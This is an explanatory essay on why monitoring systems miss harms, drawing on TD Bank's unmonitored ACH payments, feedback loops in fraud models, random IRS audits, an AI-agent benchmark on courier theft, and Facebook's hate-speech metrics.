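The gap became hard to ignore because TD Bank was replacing its software. In the summer of 2023 an outside consultant warned that alerts would rise sharply, partly because the new system would receive more payments. "WOW, there is a significant difference," one senior manager wrote. A later presentation put the increase in payments at $220 billion a month, or 123%, which implies the old system covered about $180 billion. The bank estimated it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff.

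That estimate largely explains why nobody had acted. Executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". In one review of the scenarios for high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false positives. When staff asked for a scenario designed for Zelle, managers replied that new scenarios were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

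Prosecutors also learned of the gap late, and TD Bank lost part of its credit for cooperating because it had not disclosed it. The plea agreement, quoted in Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024), calls it "a well-known and significant transaction monitoring gap". The law firm puts the combined penalties at about $3 billion. The OCC also capped the bank's assets.

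FinCEN found about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank had not properly reported. The full figure may be much larger. A consultant is re-examining transactions from 2018 onwards, including those the old software never received, and must report by April 2027.

### How to find payments that never arrived

Senior staff at TD Bank knew about the U.S. Bank case. After it became public in February 2018, an executive assured an internal committee that TD Bank did "a lot of analysis and work below each threshold". But the bank had effectively stopped this work by the start of that year because of limited resources and competing priorities. From 2018 to 2022, it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

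Testing all 40 would not have revealed the ACH gap. Like U.S. Bank's Western Union transfers, the missing payments had no scores, so no sample drawn from the monitor's records could include them. A planted test could reveal the gap, but only if testers send the payment from an ordinary customer account, because feeding it straight into the monitor skips the step that failed.

The direct check is a reconciliation, which compares what the monitor received with an independent record of everything it should have received. A bank already has such a record in its ledger. The table shows a month at an imaginary bank:

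| Payment type | In the ledger | Received by the monitor | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic ACH | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 |
| International ACH | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Wire transfers | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Zelle | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

This check takes far less work than measuring recall. Nobody has to decide whether a payment is suspicious, and computers can count every payment, so no sample is needed. But the payment types have to be narrow enough. TD Bank's coverage assessments went wrong because they treated domestic and international ACH as one category.

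Monitoring can fail even when the record counts match. In July 2023 TD Bank discovered that some of its international wires carried the wrong country code. In June, 7.31% of outgoing international wires were coded "US" instead of their real destination, so scenarios for high-risk countries missed them. Staff believed the fault could be ten years old. All of those wires would have appeared in the "received" column. To find this kind of error, the bank has to count the records and also compare the contents of each one with the original.

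TD Bank's Zelle payments would have passed the count too once the bank added them to the wire scenarios. Someone also needed to compare the scenarios' thresholds with Zelle's limits, or ask what a launderer would have to do to set off an alert.

The independent record can also be incomplete. Until April 2021, TD Bank let customers exchange cash for an official bank cheque without first depositing it in an account, so the exchange did not appear on their statements. The bank filed no SARs on more than $125 million in cash that Sze's network used to buy cheques this way. A reconciliation based on account statements would have missed these exchanges, so the bank has to start with a list of every way money can enter or leave.

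Even if a reconciliation finds every gap, someone must be willing to fund the repair. In September 2019, a committee of senior executives learned that 1.6 million customers had never received a risk score. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. The committee recommended against any work specific to these customers, partly because it would compete with other projects, and discussed how to "align on messaging to regulators".

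### What bank examiners look at in 2026

US regulators changed or proposed to change much of their approach to bank monitoring in 2026. Most of the changes give banks more discretion.

The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026, jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance, but they may act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

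The guidance keeps two ideas that bear on misses. One is "effective challenge", critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. U.S. Bank's arrangement, in which the manager of the software wrote the validation document for a colleague to sign, would fail this standard. The other is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened. This is hard to do for money laundering because a bank seldom learns whether a payment that nobody investigated was laundering.

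The guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are changing quickly. It also leaves out fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A scenario that flags $10,000 in five days could well be such a rule, depending on how the bank chose the figure. TD Bank had its scenarios validated as a model, and in 2017 the validators told it to pay attention to catching true positives as well as avoiding false ones. A bank that now decides its scenarios are not models might skip that kind of review.

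The larger problem is that guidance about models does not naturally lead anyone to look for payments that no model examines. It encourages banks to keep an inventory of their models, but TD Bank's domestic ACH payments would not have appeared in that inventory.

Separate rules govern anti-money-laundering programmes as a whole, and FinCEN proposed rewriting its own in April 2026. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank carried it out, according to FinCEN's summary (2026). Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions. The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator proposed matching rules.

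The Federal Reserve published its own version in July. It too would focus on "significant or systemic" failures, but it omits a requirement to notify and consult FinCEN 30 days before a significant supervisory action, as the accounting firm BDO (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these programme rules as proposals in late October, and none seems to have been finalised by early December. If FinCEN finalises its rule as drafted, banks will have about 12 months to comply. Separately, the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule in August 2026 on supervisory criticism and look-backs.

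In November the OCC addressed part of what SR 26-2 leaves out. Its framework for examiners, OCC (2026), is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, and it calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. It suggests basing the strength of controls on what could happen if a system fails, rather than on how sophisticated the system is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts documents. The framework also suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which is useful advice for anyone worried about misses. But it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

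### The case for and against lighter supervision

FinCEN argues that current rules turn compliance into box-ticking, and that banks should be free to move effort from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. The TD Bank case gives this argument some support. Parts of the bank's programme "appeared adequate on paper", according to the Statement of Facts. It had written policies, a qualified compliance officer, audits and plans for fixing what the audits found. Regulators examined it regularly under the older, stricter approach, but the ACH gap still lasted more than a decade, so more findings about paperwork would probably not have helped.

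The case against is that fewer outsiders will be looking for what monitoring misses, and that they will have less power to act on small signs of trouble. At TD Bank, an overdue review and an outdated list of countries were signs that the bank had stopped updating its monitoring, though faults like these can look isolated and technical. Examiners who may act only on a significant or systemic failure must first establish that there is one, which is difficult when the bank doesn't know about it or doesn't tell them. It also matters that TD Bank's executives attended four presentations about the gap and did nothing until a regulator heard of it.

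An international assessment gives the critics some general support. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported in December that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, and two other bodies had concluded that the United States is falling short. The assessment covers the country's overall performance, so it doesn't settle whether these particular changes will make things better or worse.

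After a regulator identified the gap, TD Bank said it had not monitored domestic ACH payments because it had historically rated them low-risk. The bank later could not find any document recording that analysis, and its own 2012 assessment had rated the risk as medium, largely because nobody was monitoring the payments. According to BDO, FinCEN's proposal would explicitly require banks to document their risk assessments. Examiners could then ask to see a bank's reason for excluding each payment type before accepting the exclusion.

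## Fraud models that learn only from the cases they flagged

TD Bank left the rules in its monitoring software almost unchanged for years. Fraud departments at online businesses tend instead to train machine-learning models on past cases, and they have the computing power to retrain them every day, as Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021).

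Frequent retraining helps a model keep up with criminals who change their methods. But an earlier model selected most of the past cases used for retraining. If that model missed a kind of fraud, the new training data may contain few examples of it, or examples marked as honest transactions.

### How the loop works

The cycle that Tax and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. **Score.** The model scores each transaction on how likely it is to be fraudulent.
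2. **Alert.** The system sends the highest-scoring transactions to investigators. It may also block some automatically.
3. **Investigation.** An investigator decides whether each alert was fraud.
4. **Label.** The company stores that decision as its record of the truth.
5. **Retraining.** The company trains the next model on these records, often counting every transaction that nobody investigated as legitimate.

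These labels are selective because they cover only the cases someone chose to investigate. Retraining on them creates a label feedback loop, in which fraud that one model missed is labelled as honest behaviour in the next model's training data.

Suppose 100,000 transactions include 1,000 frauds. Half are purchases with stolen cards (type A) and half are purchases from hijacked accounts (type B). The model raises 1,000 alerts.

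| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Missed | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Recall | 80% | 10% | 45% |

The company's records show 450 frauds, 89% of them involving stolen cards. If staff test the model on these known frauds, it will appear to have a recall of 100%, because it flagged every one. They may also decide that hijacked accounts are a minor problem and assign their specialists to stolen cards.

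The company then retrains its model on data in which 50 of the type B frauds are labeled as fraud and 450 as legitimate. A model that fits these data well will give similar transactions low scores. Suppose the next 1,000 alerts catch 450 type A frauds and 10 type B frauds. Known fraud has risen from 450 to 460 cases and precision from 45% to 46%, so the retraining appears to have worked. If type B fraud later doubles, the company will find 20 cases instead of 10.

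In practice, this feedback loop is often weaker. The two kinds of fraud may look similar enough that a model trained on one catches some of the other. The owner of a hijacked account may also complain, which gives the company a label that didn't come from an alert. The loop is most dangerous for harms that nobody reports, such as money laundering.

Some newer systems run the cycle automatically. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce risk system, built on a large language model, that starts a new round of training when its seven-day health score drops 5% below the stable level that followed the last update. The new training data come from cases that experts have annotated, and successive rounds raised the score. This should help with new frauds that experts see, but a fraud that never reaches an expert may not lower the score and so may not trigger retraining.

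### What a random check finds, and what it costs

The company could find type B by investigating a random sample of the 99,000 transactions that the model didn't flag. If it reviewed 2,000 of them, it would probably find about 11 frauds, nine of them type B. That would contradict the company's records, in which type B makes up only 11% of fraud.

Eleven cases are also enough for a rough estimate of recall. They imply about 545 misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 270 to 970. That puts recall between 32% and 62%, a wide range but well below 100%.

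The review takes twice as many investigations as the alerts did but finds only 11 frauds, compared with 450 from the alerts. A below-threshold test like U.S. Bank's would take less work, but it might find no type B fraud if the model scores those transactions very low.

A random check that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Statisticians use the rule of three: if *n* random checks find no cases, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. It follows from asking how high the rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of finding nothing:

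(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

In the first section's example, about 1 in 3,300 unflagged items was harmful. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of them and found nothing could conclude only that the rate was below 3 in 1,000, which is ten times the true figure. The number of checks rises quickly as the harm becomes rarer:

| Rate of misses to rule out | Random checks needed, all clean |
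|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or more | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 or more | 300,000 |

These numbers become impractical for email fraud. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (Brabec, Šrajer and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that Cisco built for emails that trick employees into sending money or data, often by impersonating a boss or supplier. The paper estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 emails is such an attack.

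At the higher rate, to show that the detector catches at least 90% of attacks, Cisco would have to show that missed attacks make up less than 1 in 100,000 emails. That would require checking 300,000 emails and finding no missed attacks. One member of the team reviews between 10 and 50 flagged emails each working day. At 50 a day, checking 300,000 would take about 24 years.

Privacy is an even bigger obstacle, since the researchers generally can't read ordinary customer emails. Brabec and colleagues say measuring recall is "impossible". Instead, they keep precision high, mostly above 80%, and try to increase the share of all emails that the detector flags. If precision holds steady while that share rises, the detector must be catching more attacks, but that could be because attackers are sending more of them. Customers report some missed attacks, though some report far more than others.

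### When more investigations don't help

A fraud model may not correct its own mistakes as investigations accumulate, as Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) show in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. They simulated an insurer that decides which claims to investigate, and examined whether its model's estimates would converge on the true values, a property statisticians call consistency.

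Each claim had two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, with values between 0 and 1. The probability that a claim was fraudulent was

1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are weights that the model had to learn. Both true weights were 1, and the model started with estimates of 2 and 1. After each investigation it updated the weights using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. The researchers ran each strategy 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run.

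The usual strategy is to investigate the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In the simulation, this was always a claim with both characteristics equal to 1. Such claims reveal only the sum of the weights. About 88% of them are fraudulent, which implies that the weights add up to 2. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit that result as well as 1 and 1, and the model's estimates settled on wrong values.

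Given the starting estimates, the weights come out at about 1.5 and 0.5. An insurer using them would expect fraud in 82% of claims with only the first characteristic and 62% of claims with only the second, but the true figure for both is 73%. Investigating more claims of the same kind would never correct these errors.

Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random instead, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk. An insurer would then be three times as likely to investigate a claim rated at 60% as one rated at 20%. This produced a varied set of claims, and the estimates converged on the true weights. But the insurer catches less fraud in the meantime. In this setup, about 73% of the randomised investigations would find fraud, compared with 88% under the usual strategy.

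The researchers prove that the standard updating formulas still apply as long as the insurer chooses which claims to investigate using only what it has already observed. But learning can fail if the investigated claims vary too little. They conjecture that learning succeeds if the average of the matrices xxᵀ over all investigated claims converges to a matrix that has an inverse. When every investigated claim is (1, 1), the average is a matrix of four ones, which has no inverse. The researchers have not proved the conjecture, or that their own strategy is consistent.

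They also compared their strategy with Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing learning against immediate results. Thompson sampling divided the claims into 50 groups, drew a plausible fraud rate for each from what it had learned so far, then investigated a claim from the group with the highest draw. It soon learned the rates in high-fraud groups but did poorly in low-fraud ones because it seldom investigated them. The new strategy had an advantage in this comparison because it started with the correct formula for how fraud depends on the claim, while Thompson sampling had to learn about each group separately.

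A real insurer doesn't know the correct formula, and its fraudsters change their behaviour. Fraud is also much rarer in practice than in the main simulation, where at least half of all claims were fraudulent. Researchers would need a large set of claims that an insurer had picked at random to investigate to find out how often real models get stuck in this way.

### Labels that are late or wrong

Even when the truth about a case comes out, it may come too late. Tax and colleagues say that investigations take minutes to days, while outside reports of fraud, such as notices from card issuers, can take weeks. Until fraud is confirmed, a correct alert can look like a false alarm.

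*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes a fraud at Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company where He and Loh work. In the first half of 2025, criminals linked stolen credit cards to fake Grab accounts, added money to the accounts and spent it with merchants who were part of the scheme. He and Loh later ran the data through a detector that needs no labels. It looks for merchants where an unusually large share of transactions comes from suspicious devices, such as jailbroken phones, and flags the users involved.

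On one day of the attack, the detector flagged 466 users at seven merchants. Only 81 of them were on the police list that served as the record of confirmed fraud, so precision appeared to be 17%. But the list had stopped growing partway through the attack. The researchers He and Loh therefore picked 20 of the other 385 users at random and looked up what had happened to them about 15 months later. Grab had deactivated all 20, and their case notes were consistent with payment fraud.

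None of the 20 sampled users was honest, so by the rule of three, a quick estimate, honest users probably make up less than 15% of the 385. At least 327 of the 385 would then be fraudsters, which would bring precision to 87% or more. He and Loh get the same figure with a more exact method.

A later ban does not prove that a user was committing fraud on the day of the flag, and Grab recorded many of these bans under later cases. But the detector stopped flagging users when the attack ended, which supports He and Loh's reading. If most of its alerts had been false alarms about ordinary customers, it would probably have kept flagging them.

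The recall figures need more caution because they count only known fraudsters. The suspicious-device signal was present for 56% of the fraudsters on the police list, so the detector would have missed the rest. In a separate case involving discount codes, the detector's recall was over 99%, but that figure counts only accounts that Grab's reviewers had already blocked.

If Grab had trained a model on the police list at the time, the model would have treated all 385 users as honest. Missing labels can also distort comparisons between models. In the simulated payments used by *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a money-laundering detection project, only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label. Payments designed to evade detection receive a label about half as often as standard ones, so a model that is unusually good at finding them will score lower than it should.

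An earlier simulation looked at the reverse mistake, in which a company treats everything its model blocks as proven fraud. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, used more than 500,000 real applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. They set the threshold so that the model would flag 5% of honest applicants, which is about five times the number of fraudsters. The honest people the model blocked then went into the next round of training data labelled as fraudsters.

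By the last of the four rounds, the model was flagging about 30% of honest applicants in the older age group, up from 8% at the start. Measured with the contaminated labels, the overall rate still appeared to be 5%. The gap between the age groups tended to widen even when each group had its own threshold. The simulation assumed that missed fraud would eventually be discovered, so all of this damage came from false alarms.

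### An AI agent that learned from a risk engine's decisions

An AI agent can make the same mistake when it analyses a company's records. *ARGO-BENCH* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models on 210 business tasks at a simulated food-delivery company in New York. The researchers built the simulation, so they knew which couriers were thieves, including those the company had never caught.

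In one task, the company's automated risk engine had first warned 308 couriers in the second half of the year but had not deactivated them. The agent had to find and deactivate those who were stealing orders. The longer version of the instructions described how the theft worked and what it cost. It also suggested looking at how the engine had treated couriers it warned in the first half of the year to learn how to tell thieves from unlucky couriers.

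GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used those earlier decisions as labels. It counted a courier as a thief if the engine had deactivated the account or staff had confirmed a theft, and as honest otherwise. It then trained several kinds of classifier and tested the result on couriers from a later period, where the AUC was .932.

AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a set of scores ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a courier labelled a thief, has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. So .932 is a very good result, but it measures agreement with the old labels, and those were badly wrong on one side:

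| The engine's decision, first half of the year | Thieves | Not thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated | 199 | 4 | 203 |
| Never deactivated | 254 | 202 | 456 |
| Total | 453 | 206 | 659 |

When the engine deactivated a courier, it was right 98% of the time. But it caught only 44% of the thieves, and most of the couriers it left alone were thieves. Many of Astra's examples of honest couriers were therefore thieves. By definition, the engine had also not caught any of the 308 couriers under review, so a classifier that imitated the engine would tend to clear them.

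After applying further rules about costs and eligibility, Astra deactivated only one courier, who was not among the 78 thieves it was supposed to find. Astra did write in its notes that the labels were only proxies.

The shorter instructions left out the description of the theft, its costs and the suggestion about the engine's history. Given these instructions, Astra compared physical evidence about the deliveries with the buildings they were meant for. It caught 40 of the 78 thieves and banned no innocent couriers. It also deactivated 25 couriers who were guilty of something else. Across 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the average score rose from 8.8 to 32.0 out of 100 with the shorter instructions, though six combinations did worse.

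The instructions had pointed Astra towards the bad labels, so the task doesn't show that AI models would choose them unprompted. The two versions of the task also differed in three ways, and each combination attempted each version only once. But a manager could easily give the same advice, since past decisions are an obvious place to start. The company's data already contained the evidence that separated thieves from unlucky couriers.

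### Ways out of the loop

Random investigation is the simplest remedy for missed fraud, but it doesn't help with transactions that a company blocks automatically, because nobody finds out whether those were fraudulent. Tax and colleagues say that companies commonly deal with this by keeping a control group, a small share of transactions that they always approve.

A control group of 1% in the worked example would contain 1,000 transactions, about 10 of them fraudulent. If the system normally blocks whatever it flags, it would have stopped four or five of these frauds, and the losses on them are the cost of running the control group. The rest would have gone through anyway. Tax and colleagues consider the cost high, and 10 frauds per round are few to learn from. The company would also knowingly let some customers come to harm.

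Deliberate exploration, such as the randomised strategy of Revelas and colleagues, combines learning with the search for fraud, but it can catch far fewer frauds when fraud is rare. Suppose the model in the worked example assigns accurate average fraud probabilities of 45% to the 1,000 flagged transactions and 0.56% to the other 99,000. Choosing transactions in proportion to risk would send 55% of investigations to the unflagged ones, because there are so many of them. A thousand investigations would then catch about 206 frauds, compared with 450 if they all went to flagged transactions.

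A company could limit the loss by reserving 100 of its 1,000 investigations for random checks, but these would find a missed fraud only about once every two rounds. Tax and colleagues suggest that it is more efficient to explore cases where the model is most uncertain, or where a mistake would cost least. However, a model caught in a feedback loop may be confidently wrong about type B, so its uncertainty may not lead investigators there.

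A company can try to get more out of the labels it already has through statistical correction. One method, inverse propensity weighting, counts each investigated case in inverse proportion to its chance of being investigated. In the worked example, every alert was certain to be investigated, so each counts once. Transactions in the random review had about a 1 in 50 chance, so each counts about 50 times, and the 11 frauds found there represent the roughly 545 that the company missed.

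This correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less stable, since one extra fraud found in the random review adds 50 to the estimated total. Tax and colleagues warn that the added variability can make the corrected model worse than the biased one. The correction also fails for cases that had no chance of being investigated, because there are no examples of them to weight.

Customer complaints and card issuers' reports of stolen cards don't depend on the model's score, and they take less effort to gather because someone else collects them. Tax and colleagues describe an approach that trains one model on investigators' findings and another on these outside reports, which often arrive much later.

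A second detector can also supply cases that the first would not have selected. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026), a new model ran for five months alongside rules for detecting misuse of a security company's products. Investigators reviewed 173 of the model's alerts and found 23 real cases, 19 of which the rules' high-priority queue had missed. The rules found more cases overall (71) but required 1,925 reviews.

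Outside evidence also has gaps, since victims don't report every fraud and a second detector may miss the same cases as the first. A company that wants to know how much fraud it misses will still need some random checks.

### Random audits at the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns nationwide, as well as returns that look suspicious. It takes account of characteristics such as self-employment when it draws the sample. The IRS uses the results from the random sample to estimate part of the tax gap, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time.

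The US tax gap averaged $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 15% of all tax owed. Late payments and enforcement brought in $68 billion of it. If the IRS had judged the problem by the money it recovered, it would have counted less than a seventh of the total.

Random audits also miss some unpaid tax, even when examiners have the return in front of them. GAO notes that the IRS applies a statistical correction for this, which nearly doubles the result. Any random check has the same problem. If the investigators in the worked example recognised only half of the frauds they looked at, they would find five or six instead of 11 and underestimate the misses by half. The rule of three also assumes that reviewers recognise every case they see.

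The IRS has piloted an AI method for choosing which taxpayers to audit for this sample, but GAO found that the agency had not documented the method's key components and technical specifications. This matters because the estimate is sound only if every return has some chance of selection, ideally a known one. Otherwise, a model trained on past audits could make the sample less likely to include the kinds of tax evasion that those audits missed.

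The main performance measure for the agency's ordinary audits provides no such check on misses. For one automated program that selects returns, GAO found that this measure was the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any change to the tax owed. A low rate means few false alarms, but it doesn't measure evasion in the returns the program passed over. Some of the program's risk scores had not been updated since 2001. The IRS was testing a new scoring model and judged the pilot partly by the revenue from its audits, which also leaves out returns that nobody audited.

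## Facebook in 2021: two very different figures for one system

In 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found over 97% before any user reported it. According to estimates in internal documents, Facebook was removing less than 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be right, because the 97% is a share of the posts Facebook removed and the 5% is a share of all hateful posts. The 97% figure has a similar limit to the IRS's no-change rate, which covers only the returns the IRS audited.

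### What the figures measured

Facebook called the published figure its proactive rate, meaning the percentage of the content it acted on that it had found before a user reported it. This definition comes from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021), by Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president of integrity, who was in charge of enforcing its content rules. For hate speech, the rate rose from about 24% in late 2017 to 80.5% in late 2019 and 97% at the end of 2020, according to Facebook (2021).

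The internal estimates became public through two leaks. In December 2020, BuzzFeed News reported on a departing data scientist's farewell note. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave a much larger set of documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Wall Street Journal. The opening of the Journal's story, which Fox Business republished as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, covers two of the estimates. Kissane quotes from the documents in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*.

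| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | A senior engineer | Automated systems removed posts that generated 2% of views of hate speech |
| December 2020 | The departing data scientist | Facebook deleted less than 5% of hate speech; more rigorous estimates were closer to 3% |
| March 2021 | Another team | Automated systems removed posts that generated 3% to 5% of views of hate speech |

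For posts that incited violence, the March 2021 estimate was 0.6%. As Kissane notes, Haugen disclosed documents that contradicted Facebook's public statements, so the record may omit staff who disagreed with these estimates. Still, the three estimates are close.

Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 400. Its software found 388 of those first, and users reported the other 12. The proactive rate is 388 out of 400, or 97%. Recall is 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. The proactive rate leaves out the 9,600 posts that stayed up.

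The proactive rate can even rise because a safeguard is getting worse. Suppose the software's performance stays the same but the company makes it harder for users to report posts:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removed after software found them | 388 | 388 |
| Removed after a user reported them | 388 | 12 |
| Proactive rate | 50% | 97% |
| Recall | 7.8% | 4.0% |

In 2019, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and added obstacles to reporting. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) quotes an employee who wrote, "We may have moved the needle too far." The company later removed some of the obstacles.

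But this can't explain most of the rise. Hate speech removals grew more than fifteenfold between Facebook's first report of them and mid-2021. The proactive rate also rose, so the number of removals that began with software grew roughly 60-fold. The software had improved a great deal, but it still missed most hate speech.

People easily mistake a proactive rate for recall. In April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Senate hearing that AI flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content "that we take down" before any human saw it. The next day he told a House committee that the company's systems could identify and take down 99% of such content "in our system". Kissane, who compares the two statements, also quotes news outlets that reported Facebook's 95% proactive rate for 2020 as the share of all hate speech it caught. Some outlets also assumed that nobody had seen these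 posts, though a post can have many views before software or a user flags it.

### Why the software removed so little

Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, explains that Facebook had a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would have deleted more posts that described or condemned hate speech. In less certain cases, the software could show a post to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

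According to an internal memo that Kissane quotes, the high threshold limited what the usual method could achieve. Paying people to label 100,000 posts, training a classifier on them and deleting automatically at 95% precision was "just never going to make much of a dent". The 2019 engineer thought that even 10% to 20% would be hard to exceed without a major change in strategy.

The missed violations also weakened the penalties for repeat offenders. Facebook punished a group only after five strikes, and the departing data scientist pointed out that with 95% of violations missed, it might take 100 violations to reach five strikes.

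### Facebook's first objection: views and posts

Rosen responded to the BuzzFeed story by saying that the data scientist's calculation "incorrectly compares views and content". The data scientist had anticipated this objection and thought it did not change the conclusion.

A rough calculation reproduces the estimate. The data scientist put hate speech at 1 in 1,000 pieces of content, or 5 million of the 5 billion that users posted each day. Over the 92 days of the third quarter of 2020, that comes to 460 million pieces of hate speech. Facebook removed 22.1 million in that quarter, or 4.8% of the total.

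The 1 in 1,000 closely matches a figure that Facebook had published for *views*, not posts. If hateful posts attract twice as many views as average, then 0.1% of views corresponds to only 0.05% of posts. There would be 230 million hateful posts instead of 460 million, and Facebook would have removed nearly 10% of them. So Rosen had a point, but hateful posts would need at least ten times as many views as the average post for Facebook to have removed even half of them.

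The employees who estimated shares of views used another method. According to Ars Technica, Facebook takes a sample of posts, runs its AI tools on them and has human moderators check the results. If the sample comes from posts that people have seen, it would leave out posts deleted on upload, so this method could understate what the software achieves. The data scientist's calculation doesn't have this problem because it starts from the number of removals, and it gave a similar answer.

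### Facebook's second objection: prevalence

In October 2021, after the Haugen disclosures, Rosen agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Rosen argued that the right measure was prevalence, the percentage of all views on the platform that are views of violating content. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, describes how the company estimates it:

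1. Staff draw a sample of content that people saw on Facebook.
2. They send it to reviewers who cover different languages and regions.
3. The reviewers label each item as hate speech or not.
4. The share labelled as hate speech is the estimated prevalence.

Facebook counts views because a few posts can account for most of the exposure. If one hateful post has a million views and 1,000 others have ten each, the first is 0.1% of the posts but gets 99% of the views. Removing it prevents far more harm than removing the other 1,000.

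This is a serious attempt to measure misses because it examines a random sample of what the safeguard let through, which neither U.S. Bank nor TD Bank did. The method also suits content moderation better than banking, since a reviewer can often judge a post by reading it but can rarely tell from a payment what it was for.

Hate speech prevalence was 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2020 and fell to 0.05%, or 5 views in 10,000, by the second quarter of 2021. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Rosen (2021) reported a further fall and announced that the accounting firm EY would audit the company's figures.

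Prevalence can fall even if the software isn't catching more. Suppose the 9,600 missed posts in the example get 100 views each, out of 960 million views on the platform. Prevalence is 960,000 out of 960 million, or 0.1%. If Facebook changes its ranking so that each of these posts gets only 50 views, and other posts get the views they lose, prevalence falls to 0.05% while recall stays at 4%.

Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, attributed the first large drop in prevalence "mainly" to changes in how posts were ranked in News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees. By October 2021, Rosen credited AI systems with a significant portion of the overall fall. Users who saw half as much hate speech were better off whatever the cause. But the reply did not refute the leaked estimates, because a prevalence of 0.05% is compatible with missing 95% of hateful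 posts.

Facebook could have settled the matter by publishing recall alongside prevalence, measured by posts and by views. It had the data to estimate both.

### Where prevalence fails

Random checks need very large samples to measure rare harms. Under Wei and colleagues' formula, estimating a prevalence of 0.05% to within a fifth of its true value takes about 192,000 labelled views, and a harm 100 times rarer takes about 19 million.

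A worldwide average also barely reflects what happens in small languages. Suppose a language accounts for 0.1% of views and 1% of those views contain hate speech, which is 20 times the average. That adds only 0.001 percentage points to global prevalence, so the published figure would barely change if moderation in that language collapsed. Kissane quotes an internal study which found that Facebook acted on 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan. The company had no dictionary of slurs in the country's languages.

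The average also doesn't show who the targets are. Abril (2020) reported that the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights group, wanted figures for specific communities, such as Muslims, Black people and Jews. Abuse of a small group of users can rise sharply while total prevalence falls.

Some violations are hard to recognise from the post alone. A message such as "see you at the bus stop" may be a threat if the recipient knows the sender. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that its prevalence figure for bullying covers only cases that reviewers can identify without a deeper understanding of context. (Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in October 2021.)

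The labels can also be wrong. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. Presumably, reviewers had been overlooking violations and the earlier figures were too low. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar explanation for a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook. Because better labelling can raise a measured rate by about half, anyone comparing prevalence across years needs to know whether the labelling changed.

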